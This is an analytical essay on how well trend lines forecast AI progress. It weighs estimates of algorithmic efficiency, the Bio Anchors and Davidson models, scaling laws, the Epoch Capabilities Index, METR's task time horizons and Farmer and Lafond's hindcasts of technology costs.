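Ho and colleagues found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year, and a study of prices gave about threefold. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that these three prominent estimates agree by coincidence because they measure different things. He cautions that he has no experience training language models.

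Byrnes is clearly right about the third estimate, which comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper covers the cost of running finished models, not of training them. From April 2024, the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. For models that anyone can run, where competition should keep profits small, the decline was about threefold a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The rate also depended heavily on the score chosen. On a set of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Byrnes attributes most of the decline to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Distillation makes existing abilities cheaper, so the price decline is weak evidence of how fast the best models will improve.

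Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure involves double-counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' theoretical speed, buy more chips, and find that connecting them all cuts this to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider would see only the growth in chips. Multiplying that gain by the growth in chips would count the engineers' work twice. Byrnes is guessing about how Amodei counts, and he says the figure still confuses him.

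Byrnes thinks Ho and colleagues' estimate is too high because of how they treat the switch to transformers. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He thinks better data contributed more. He also separates out work on longer inputs and engineering for particular chips. Gains from chip engineering are limited because no chip can run above 100% of its capacity.

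Seven months later, Patel and Han (2026) published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which tests part of this. They took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and averaged each model's scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency and better data a 12-fold gain.

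The recipes' gain works out to 24% a year, close to Byrnes's 30%. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, much less than the 44-fold that comes from multiplying the separate gains of 3.7-fold and 12-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between refinements.

Byrnes does his own check using nanochat, a program that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a reduction of about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests factors of six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and eight from data. He chose these numbers to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. But if the hardware figure is about right, everything else contributed 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, which is less than Ho and colleagues'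 central estimate.

Both checks involve models far smaller than today's best. Patel and Han expect careful data selection to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from lower-quality text. They also argue that much of the work on model design was meant to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be seen in small runs.

Estimates that use newer models and harder tests are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks into one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. The method became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a later article, Ho reports that the method gave a central estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress a year, and that estimates for different model families ranged from twofold to 50-fold.

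Ho's own best guess is that algorithmic efficiency across all training grows tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. This includes training done after a model has learned from text, such as teaching it to reason step by step before answering. By one estimate, reasoning gave a one-off gain equivalent to ten times the compute. Ho doubts his figure too, because it implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released six years earlier, even though the two have similar designs.

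| Estimate | What developers had to match | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy in predicting text | 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Accuracy in predicting text, extrapolated from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | Scores on ten easy benchmarks, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.57× (1.49–1.65×) |
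| Ho's best guess in his Epoch AI article | General ability, all stages of training | Recent years | 10× (2–50×) |

The table supports Byrnes's main point that the estimates measure different things, but his low figure for learning methods shouldn't replace the others in a forecast, because better data and reasoning training also make models more capable. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge objects to the term "algorithmic progress" because it covers all gains that compute doesn't explain, including those from better data. The name matters less than whether the source of the gains will last. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, so developers can't keep improving them indefinitely without new material.

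### The Biological Anchors forecast

A 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now serves as a test of extrapolating these inputs. In her "biological anchors" report, she estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, using comparisons with biology such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how fast the available effective compute would grow and calculated when it would reach that amount. Her median date was around 2050.

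Ajeya Cotra expected computation per dollar to double every 2.5 years, and Epoch AI's study of 470 chips found a doubling time of 2.46 years. Since 2023 it has doubled faster, every 1.7 years. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concludes that she was also close on how quickly companies would increase their spending. This is the more impressive result, because spending depends on the decisions of a few companies and their investors. She did not account for training runs getting longer.

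Her large error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI later estimated threefold. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, or 1.7-fold a year. She then lengthened the halving time to about 32 months, because researchers had worked directly on image recognition and similar benchmarks, whereas nobody could work directly on a transformative system that did not yet exist.

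Hernandez and Brown had given reasons to adjust in the other direction. Their data showed faster progress in translation, which is closer to what language models do. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was an easy task by the time researchers measured it, and that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found. Gundlach and Lynch's price study found the same pattern, with prices falling much faster at the highest scores.

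The size of Cotra's error depends on the measure. Patel and Han's 1.57-fold figure is closer to her 1.3 than to three, while Ho's tenfold is much further from hers. The higher figures are more relevant because she was asking about the largest models. But the usual statement that she was wrong by a factor of more than two assumes that Ho and colleagues' disputed estimate is correct.

The later figures are 3.6-fold yearly growth in compute and 3.0-fold in algorithmic efficiency, which multiply to about 10.7-fold a year. With Cotra's algorithmic rate and the same compute growth, the product is 4.7-fold. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 140,000-fold at the first rate and about 2,250-fold at the second, so an error of about 2.3-fold in the yearly rate becomes an error of about 60-fold.

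*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part of predicting when advanced AI will arrive was estimating how much compute it needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Trends in spending or chips can't provide that estimate, so better figures for them would not have settled the date.

### Davidson's revision and the 2025 report card

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a new version of the model that accounts for AI speeding up later research by automating some of the work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and Davidson predicted it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

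In 2025, Crox published a report card on Davidson's model. The model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures gave about 12-fold. Davidson estimated that AI would need a million times more effective compute to go from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them. That increase would take about 15 years at 2.5-fold a year and less than six at 12-fold.

The new growth rates moved the model's predicted date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox then changed the model's starting point, assuming that AI in 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, and the two changes together moved the date to late 2028. Because companies might not be able to pay for such growth, he also assumed that growth would slow from 2025, and settled on about 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

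The input data therefore moved the date by about five years, and Crox's judgement about what AI could already do moved it by about six more. He concedes that this judgement is hard to support with evidence. His report card is good evidence that the 2023 input rates were too low, but much weaker evidence for 2030.

### Which inputs are steady enough to extrapolate

The table shows what the estimates imply if each rate holds for three years.

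| Input | Latest yearly growth | Range of estimates | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5× | 4–5× | 64–125× |
| Spending on a training run | 3.5× | 2.5–3.5×, depending on whether it includes longer runs | 16–43× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× | 2.5–4.6× |
| Length of runs | Uncertain | 1–1.5× | 1–3.4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10× (Ho's best guess) | 2–50× | 8–125,000× |

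Training compute is the best candidate for extrapolation. Growth estimates from different years and sets of models agree to within about a factor of two over three years, and the growth has continued since 2020. The trend is less dependable over a single year because a few companies train the largest models, and one company's decision to use a smaller run can flatten it.

Chip performance per dollar is also steady enough to extrapolate over three years, which is usually long enough to include a new generation of chips, and it contributes little to the total uncertainty anyway. Spending has grown at a regular rate, but only because companies kept choosing to spend more, so a forecaster should check that trend against their announced budgets and construction plans. The length of training runs doesn't have a dependable growth rate, and a forecast of total training compute already includes it.

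Algorithmic efficiency has not grown steadily enough for a single rate to describe it. Researchers agree that it has improved quickly, but Ho's range for one year is wider than the whole three-year range for compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year, Ho's range implies that effective compute grows between 10-fold and 250-fold a year, so the often-quoted 10.7-fold figure is near the bottom. A forecaster who needs one number should choose an estimate for the ability being forecast, rather than use a text-prediction figure to forecast progress in reasoning, for example.

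The two inputs are also linked. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the measured efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 came from designs that work better at larger scale, slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. Treating the two inputs as independent would then understate the risk that both fall short at once.

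## From more compute to new abilities

Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately a model from a larger training run will predict text, but they have no comparable rule for forecasting the abilities that come with that accuracy.

### Scaling laws

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Developers call this stage pretraining and usually measure the error as log-perplexity, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the tokens in a text it has not seen. A perfect predictor would score zero, and a model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 37% scores about 0.99 (−ln 0.37).

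Scaling laws are equations that relate this error to the size of the training run. The one that Ho and colleagues fitted has a term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the amount of text grows. If a developer divides the compute between model size and text in the best way, the two terms shrink in step and the equation reduces to

error = floor + K ÷ C^γ

where C is compute, and K and γ are constants. The floor is there because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose γ is 0.15. Ten times the compute then leaves 71% of the distance to the floor (10^−0.15 ≈ 0.71), and another tenfold increase leaves 50%.

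The equation has no term for writing, arithmetic or programming, so a developer can't use it to predict which abilities a given error will bring. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* matches some levels of error with abilities after the fact, measuring error on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The table adds the typical probability of a correct prediction at each level.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed |
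|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. He expects "further transformative capabilities" in the bottom row but does not know what they will be.

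Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against using trend lines to predict when advanced AI will arrive. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a companion piece to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that a line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But nobody knows how high the line must get before a model gains a particular ability. A forecaster can project perplexity, for example, but can't say which level corresponds to a given standard of chess. Developers have to run the model to find out how well it plays.

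Pachocki accepts the same premise but still finds the line useful. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for this but prefers it to compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

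Even a forecaster who knew the right level of log-perplexity would struggle to predict when models would reach it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the slower rate and about five months at the faster one.

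Perplexity also doesn't reflect abilities that models gain after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. On the fitted line, log-perplexity fell by only about 0.05 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Lee, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours over the same period.

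Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore strong against anyone who uses compute to predict when an ability that no model has yet shown will appear. It is weaker against forecasters who ignore the inputs and extrapolate a measured ability directly, but they need a scale for measuring ability.

### Why benchmark scores crawl, jump and level off

Benchmark scores are the most obvious scale, but they do not rise steadily even when ability does. A logistic curve shows why. It turns the difference between a model's ability and a test's difficulty into a share of correct answers:

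score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Suppose a model scores 1% and its successors improve steadily, so that the odds quadruple every six months.

| Month | Score | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | |
| 6 | 3.9% | 2.9 points |
| 12 | 13.9% | 10.0 points |
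| 18 | 39.3% | 25.4 points |
| 24 | 72.1% | 32.8 points |
| 30 | 91.2% | 19.1 points |
| 36 | 97.6% | 6.4 points |

The models' ability grew at the same rate throughout, but someone who stopped looking after six months would think they were barely improving. Someone who stopped after two years would think they were taking off, and someone who stopped after three would think they had stalled.

The odds also explain the mistake Todd admitted making with low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04, nearly as much as a rise from 10% to 20%, which multiplies them by 2.25. A rise from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only 1.23.

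MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from astronomy to international law, followed this pattern. Lee reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2 (not much better than the 25% expected from guessing), 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answers can't score much above 93%.

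The last few points on MMLU are therefore hard to interpret. If one corrects for guessing and assumes a ceiling of 93%, the 3.8 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 represent about 80% as much progress as the 11.5 points between GPT-2 and GPT-3. With a ceiling of 95%, they represent a little over half as much. A difference of a few points may also be due to chance.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI, which joins many benchmarks into one scale, is Epoch AI's answer to saturation. It uses the logistic curve with one addition:

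score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function above. Each model has a single ability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar ability, because a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score.

Benchmarks become comparable when the same model takes more than one of them. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 88% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. On the logistic curve, 88% means the model is 2 units above the easier test, and 27% means it is 1 unit below the harder test, so the tests are 3 units apart. A later model that scores 88% on the harder test must be 5 units above the easier one, even if it never took the easier one.

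Epoch AI estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using about 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed it.

The index rose faster from 2024, when developers began to train models to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration on three measures but cautions that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, and progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much. A fourth measure, the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

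### Lewis's objection: no equal units

In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that such findings are weaker than they look because no scale of AI ability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, but someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets four. The scores show who is probably better, but not by how much.

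The ECI's units depend on the assumed shape of the curve. On the logistic curve, going from 27% to 50% is one unit and going from 50% to 88% is two, but other curves that fit the data equally well would divide the range differently. Lewis considers this a minor problem because the choice of curve barely changes the overall results.

He worries more about the tests. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. Many of them cover mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which the new reasoning models were good at. The index may therefore have accelerated partly because its makers tilted it towards the models' strengths. This could also explain the WeirdML result, since WeirdML is a single test with a shallower slope. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML does not give models external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning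 has not focused on. Epoch AI also notes that there is only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The evidence does not show which explanation is right.

Lewis's objection matters most for claims about speed, such as "progress has doubled" or "AI is hitting a wall", because these claims require equal units. A forecaster who only wants to know when a model will reach a given score does not need equal units. Chess ratings, for example, predict who will win, even though 100 points need not represent the same amount of skill at every level. The forecaster does need a scale on which past progress was regular, and tests that stay the same throughout.

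### How METR measures a time horizon

Time seems to offer a consistent unit for measuring AI abilities, because an hour is always the same length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method. The International AI Safety Report uses METR's chart as a key reference, according to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

The study began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as identifying which of four files is a certain kind of program. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share trades by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours. The longest takes 30 hours.

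METR then paid professionals to do the tasks and timed them. They had about five years' experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the time for 21 tasks without timings.

Next, each AI model attempted every task about eight times, with access to software tools. METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that a program scores on a scale, METR set a pass mark based on human performance.

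It then fitted a logistic curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this equation, t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are values that METR adjusts to fit the model's results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

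OpenAI's o3, for example, had a time horizon of 110 minutes at 50% success. Time horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter. Taking five as typical, a model like o3 would succeed 80% of the time on 22-minute tasks and about 22% of the time on eight-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may reliably complete some and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

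Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's time horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). GPT-2's time horizon was only two seconds.

### From seven months to 3.6

The doubling time has fallen since then, but part of the change comes from the tasks and the starting date. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

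| Set of tasks | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Enlarged, 228 tasks | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

New tasks alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The choice of starting date affects the doubling time even more.

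In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This almost exactly matches the estimate from the original tasks for models since 2024, and is longer than the 89 days from the enlarged set. The time horizon has grown much faster since 2024 than before, but these estimates do not show that growth kept accelerating during 2026.

By early 2026 the models were becoming too capable for the test to measure well. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Setting an upper limit requires tasks that the model usually fails, and few were left. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to eight or 20 hours. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

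Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR had already been saving money by timing people on only five of the 31 tasks in its enlarged set that take eight hours or more.

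The November update added tasks that take far longer. On the new tasks whose answers can be checked, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. In March 2025 the best model's time horizon was about an hour. That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, though the two measurements come from different sets of tasks.

METR trusts its estimate of how fast time horizons are growing more than its estimate for any single model. If its tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's time horizon rises by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would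 change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a similar pattern on a separate set of tasks. It puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but finds a doubling time of 4.8 months.

### The criticisms and METR's replies

Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived. METR replies that realism affects the level of the trend line but has little effect on its slope. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, such as those with limited resources, than on clean ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both.

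METR also tested models on a small number of changes to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the staff who maintained the software. The models' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the staff's times. METR therefore treats its task times as the times a newcomer to the project would need.

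These replies are good evidence about tasks like METR's, but even METR's messiest tasks were tidy compared with writing a research paper. METR also concedes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

Witkin's complaint about the people whose completion times set the task lengths is harder to answer. Of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, only 286 succeeded, and METR averages only the times of those successes. Allowing for the failures raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler, who also points to a bias that could change the doubling time. If stronger programmers took on the harder tasks, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true trend is probably faster than METR's. Only METR has the data to check whether they did. The objection is strongest for tasks of a day or more, where METR has the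 fewest timings and where the newest models' time horizons now fall.

Marcus objects to the restriction to software as well as to the 50% success rate. He argues, for example, that a time horizon of 16 hours does not show that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He also suspects that much of the recent gain comes from tools around the model, such as programs that run and check its code. If so, the chart measures the whole system's progress and is weak evidence that larger models will continue the trend.

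METR agrees that its figure does not apply to all fields. It found similar exponential growth in other fields but at different levels, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A field where the time horizon is a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, which is three years if each doubling takes 3.6 months and nearly six years if each takes seven months.

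On reliability, METR replies that measuring 99% success would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If the curve for a model like o3 held that far, its time horizon at 99% would be about half a minute. A few faulty tasks would also ruin the measurement. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble those at 50% and 80%, which Kwa and colleagues found to be almost identical, with doubling times of 207 and 204 days. In work inside OpenAI, however, the length of task that agents completed half the time grew far faster in 2026 than the length they completed 80% of the time.

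Lewis raises a different problem with the acceleration in 2024. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, and its longer ones need many steps. A small improvement in each step produces a large improvement over a long sequence, so the longer tasks separate models more sharply. The trend line bends upwards at about the point where models finish the single steps and start on the longer tasks. The same curve also has to fit both kinds of task. When Lewis counted every short task that Opus 4.6 had failed as a pass, the model's time horizon fell by about 25%, because the fitted curve became steeper.

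If Lewis is right, the bend in 2024 is due more to changes in the tests than to changes in the models. Forecasters should still use the later rate, because future models will face long tasks. But they should not treat the ECI and the time horizon as independent evidence of an acceleration, since similar changes in the tests may have affected both.

Lewis also doubts that ability grows in proportion to the time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 719 minutes, up from 293 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. If ability were proportional to time horizon, that single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so a steady gain in ability would look exponential when measured in human hours. This doesn't affect forecasts of when models will complete month-long software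 tasks, but those forecasts don't imply that such models will be many times more capable than today's.

### Tasks that AI cannot do at all

All these scales work only for tasks on which models have some success. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works for such tasks but fails for those that AI can't do at all or does very poorly. He thinks the tasks in this second group will produce most of AI's future economic value, so people who extrapolate from current abilities will badly underestimate that value.

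The logistic curve supports the first part of his argument. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of answering each question on a test correctly, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. On a test of 100 questions, both will probably score zero, so their scores won't distinguish them. But if the odds of a correct answer quadruple every six months, the first model will reach 50% in two and a half years and the second in five.

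Erdil's examples come from economists and AI researchers. In 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, assuming that a programmer would have to write rules for every situation. Deep learning, in which a network learns from examples, removed that requirement within a decade. Between 2012 and 2019 the most successful systems learned to predict labels from examples, and a popular book described AI as "prediction machines". The book forecast cheaper predictions in more places, but systems that generate text and images followed. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention answering questions, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics.

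He sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models could affect, and assumed that automation would pay off for 23% of it. That leaves 4.6% of work, with modest savings on each task. Erdil finds the estimate reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but not for systems that can do new kinds of work.

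OpenAI's experience with mathematics fits his argument. It had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before a new model suddenly produced groundbreaking results, and nobody could have predicted from the earlier failures when that would happen.

But Erdil's cases all involve abilities that did appear, which makes them a selected sample. Robots that help elderly people out of bed were also beyond AI in 2018, and Brooks still could not find a dependable one in mid-2026. A sceptic who assumed that nothing would change would have been right about those robots but wrong about mathematics. The cases support Erdil's claim that current failure is a poor guide to the future, but they do not show that people who extrapolate usually underestimate progress.

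For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain. He estimates that the brain computes at about 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 10^24 FLOP over the billion seconds it takes a person to reach 30. The largest training runs had passed that total about two years before he wrote. In his view, developers still lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 FLOP, while developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30. Erdil expected the developers' total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of the 15 or more remaining factors of ten. He therefore estimated a chance of about 20% of finding a good enough method by then, halved it to allow for errors in his reasoning, and called the resulting 10% conservative.

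The 10% depends heavily on his assumption that every factor of ten is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, and 2030 has not arrived. His method also gave a prediction that is easier to check. He argued in March 2025 that AI would master scientific reasoning before movement and perception, because evolution has had far longer to refine the human brain for moving and seeing. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November 2026, while household robots were still struggling. But AI was already better at mathematics than at housework when Erdil wrote, so a forecaster extrapolating from AI's abilities at the time would have predicted the same order.

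## How far a trend line can be trusted

Forecasters who extend the trend in a measured ability don't have to guess how compute turns into skill, but they still need to know how large the error is likely to be. AI's record is too short to settle that, but researchers have used the longer records of other technologies to work out how quickly trend forecasts become inaccurate.

### Fifty-three technologies

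In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered yearly costs for 66 products, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. They kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Such costs tend to fall by a similar percentage each year, so they form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Most people who extend a line like this fit it to all the points and treat any departure from it as temporary. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

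this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change. The shock is random, with a typical size K, and its effect lasts. If a shortage pushes the price 20% above the old line, the forecaster expects later prices to stay 20% above it. To forecast τ years ahead from the last m yearly changes, the forecaster calculates

forecast = latest log cost + τ × average change over the last m years

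The average change depends only on the first and last values in the period, because the values in between cancel out. The choice of starting year therefore matters a great deal.

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and after τ years their combined variance is K² × τ. The forecaster may also have the wrong drift, because the average of m noisy changes has a variance of K² ÷ m. Multiplying the drift by τ multiplies that variance by τ². Together they give

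variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The typical error is the square root of this variance. With five yearly changes, the bracket is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 3 + 9/5 = 4.8 for a three-year forecast. The three-year forecast therefore has four times the variance and twice the typical error. The table gives typical errors relative to the error of that one-year forecast.

| Forecast horizon | With 5 yearly changes | With 16 yearly changes |
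|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 5.0 | 3.7 |

More history helps most with long forecasts, where an error in the drift has time to grow, but it can't remove the effect of future shocks. In practice the forecaster must also estimate K from the same few years, which doubles the expected squared error when there are only five changes. The doubling is the same at every horizon, so the three-year error is still twice the one-year error.

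### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with hindcasts, which are forecasts made with only the data available at a past date and then checked against what happened. Starting from every possible past year, they used the previous five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value. The explanation that best fit the data was that shocks come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. Their adjusted formula, which is only approximate for such short records, puts the typical three-year error at about 2.5 times the one-year error.

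Using more history reduced forecast errors, up to 16 years, the longest history with enough products to test. This suggests that most trends changed rarely enough for old data to remain useful. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels shows how wide a realistic range can be. Prices had fallen about 10% a year over 33 years, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending that rate gives about 15 cents in 2030. Yet they estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

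The test probably makes the method look better than it is, because it included only products that had improved over their complete records, which a forecaster in the past would not have had. A product whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back would probably have been excluded. The 13 excluded products include nuclear power, whose cost rose.

### From unit costs to AI scores

The formula applies most directly to AI chips, since performance per dollar is a unit cost and transistors and memory chips are among the 53 products. Applying it to AI abilities requires an assumption about how noisy their progress is.

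Comparing a product's yearly shocks with its yearly progress gives a rough estimate of how far its trend line can be trusted. For transistors, the typical shock was about half the yearly fall in log cost, and for DRAM memory chips it was about 0.84 times the yearly fall. If AI scores behaved similarly and a forecaster had five years of data, an ability forecast for three years from now would typically arrive between one and nearly two years early or late. An ability forecast for one year from now would typically be off by six to eleven months.

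There are reasons to doubt that AI scores behave like unit costs:

- A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same thing in every decade, but tests of AI keep changing. Farmer and Lafond call the lack of constant units a problem throughout their field. Televisions, for instance, improved enormously while they were getting cheaper. METR's time horizon has a constant unit, but its growth rate changed when METR enlarged its set of tasks.
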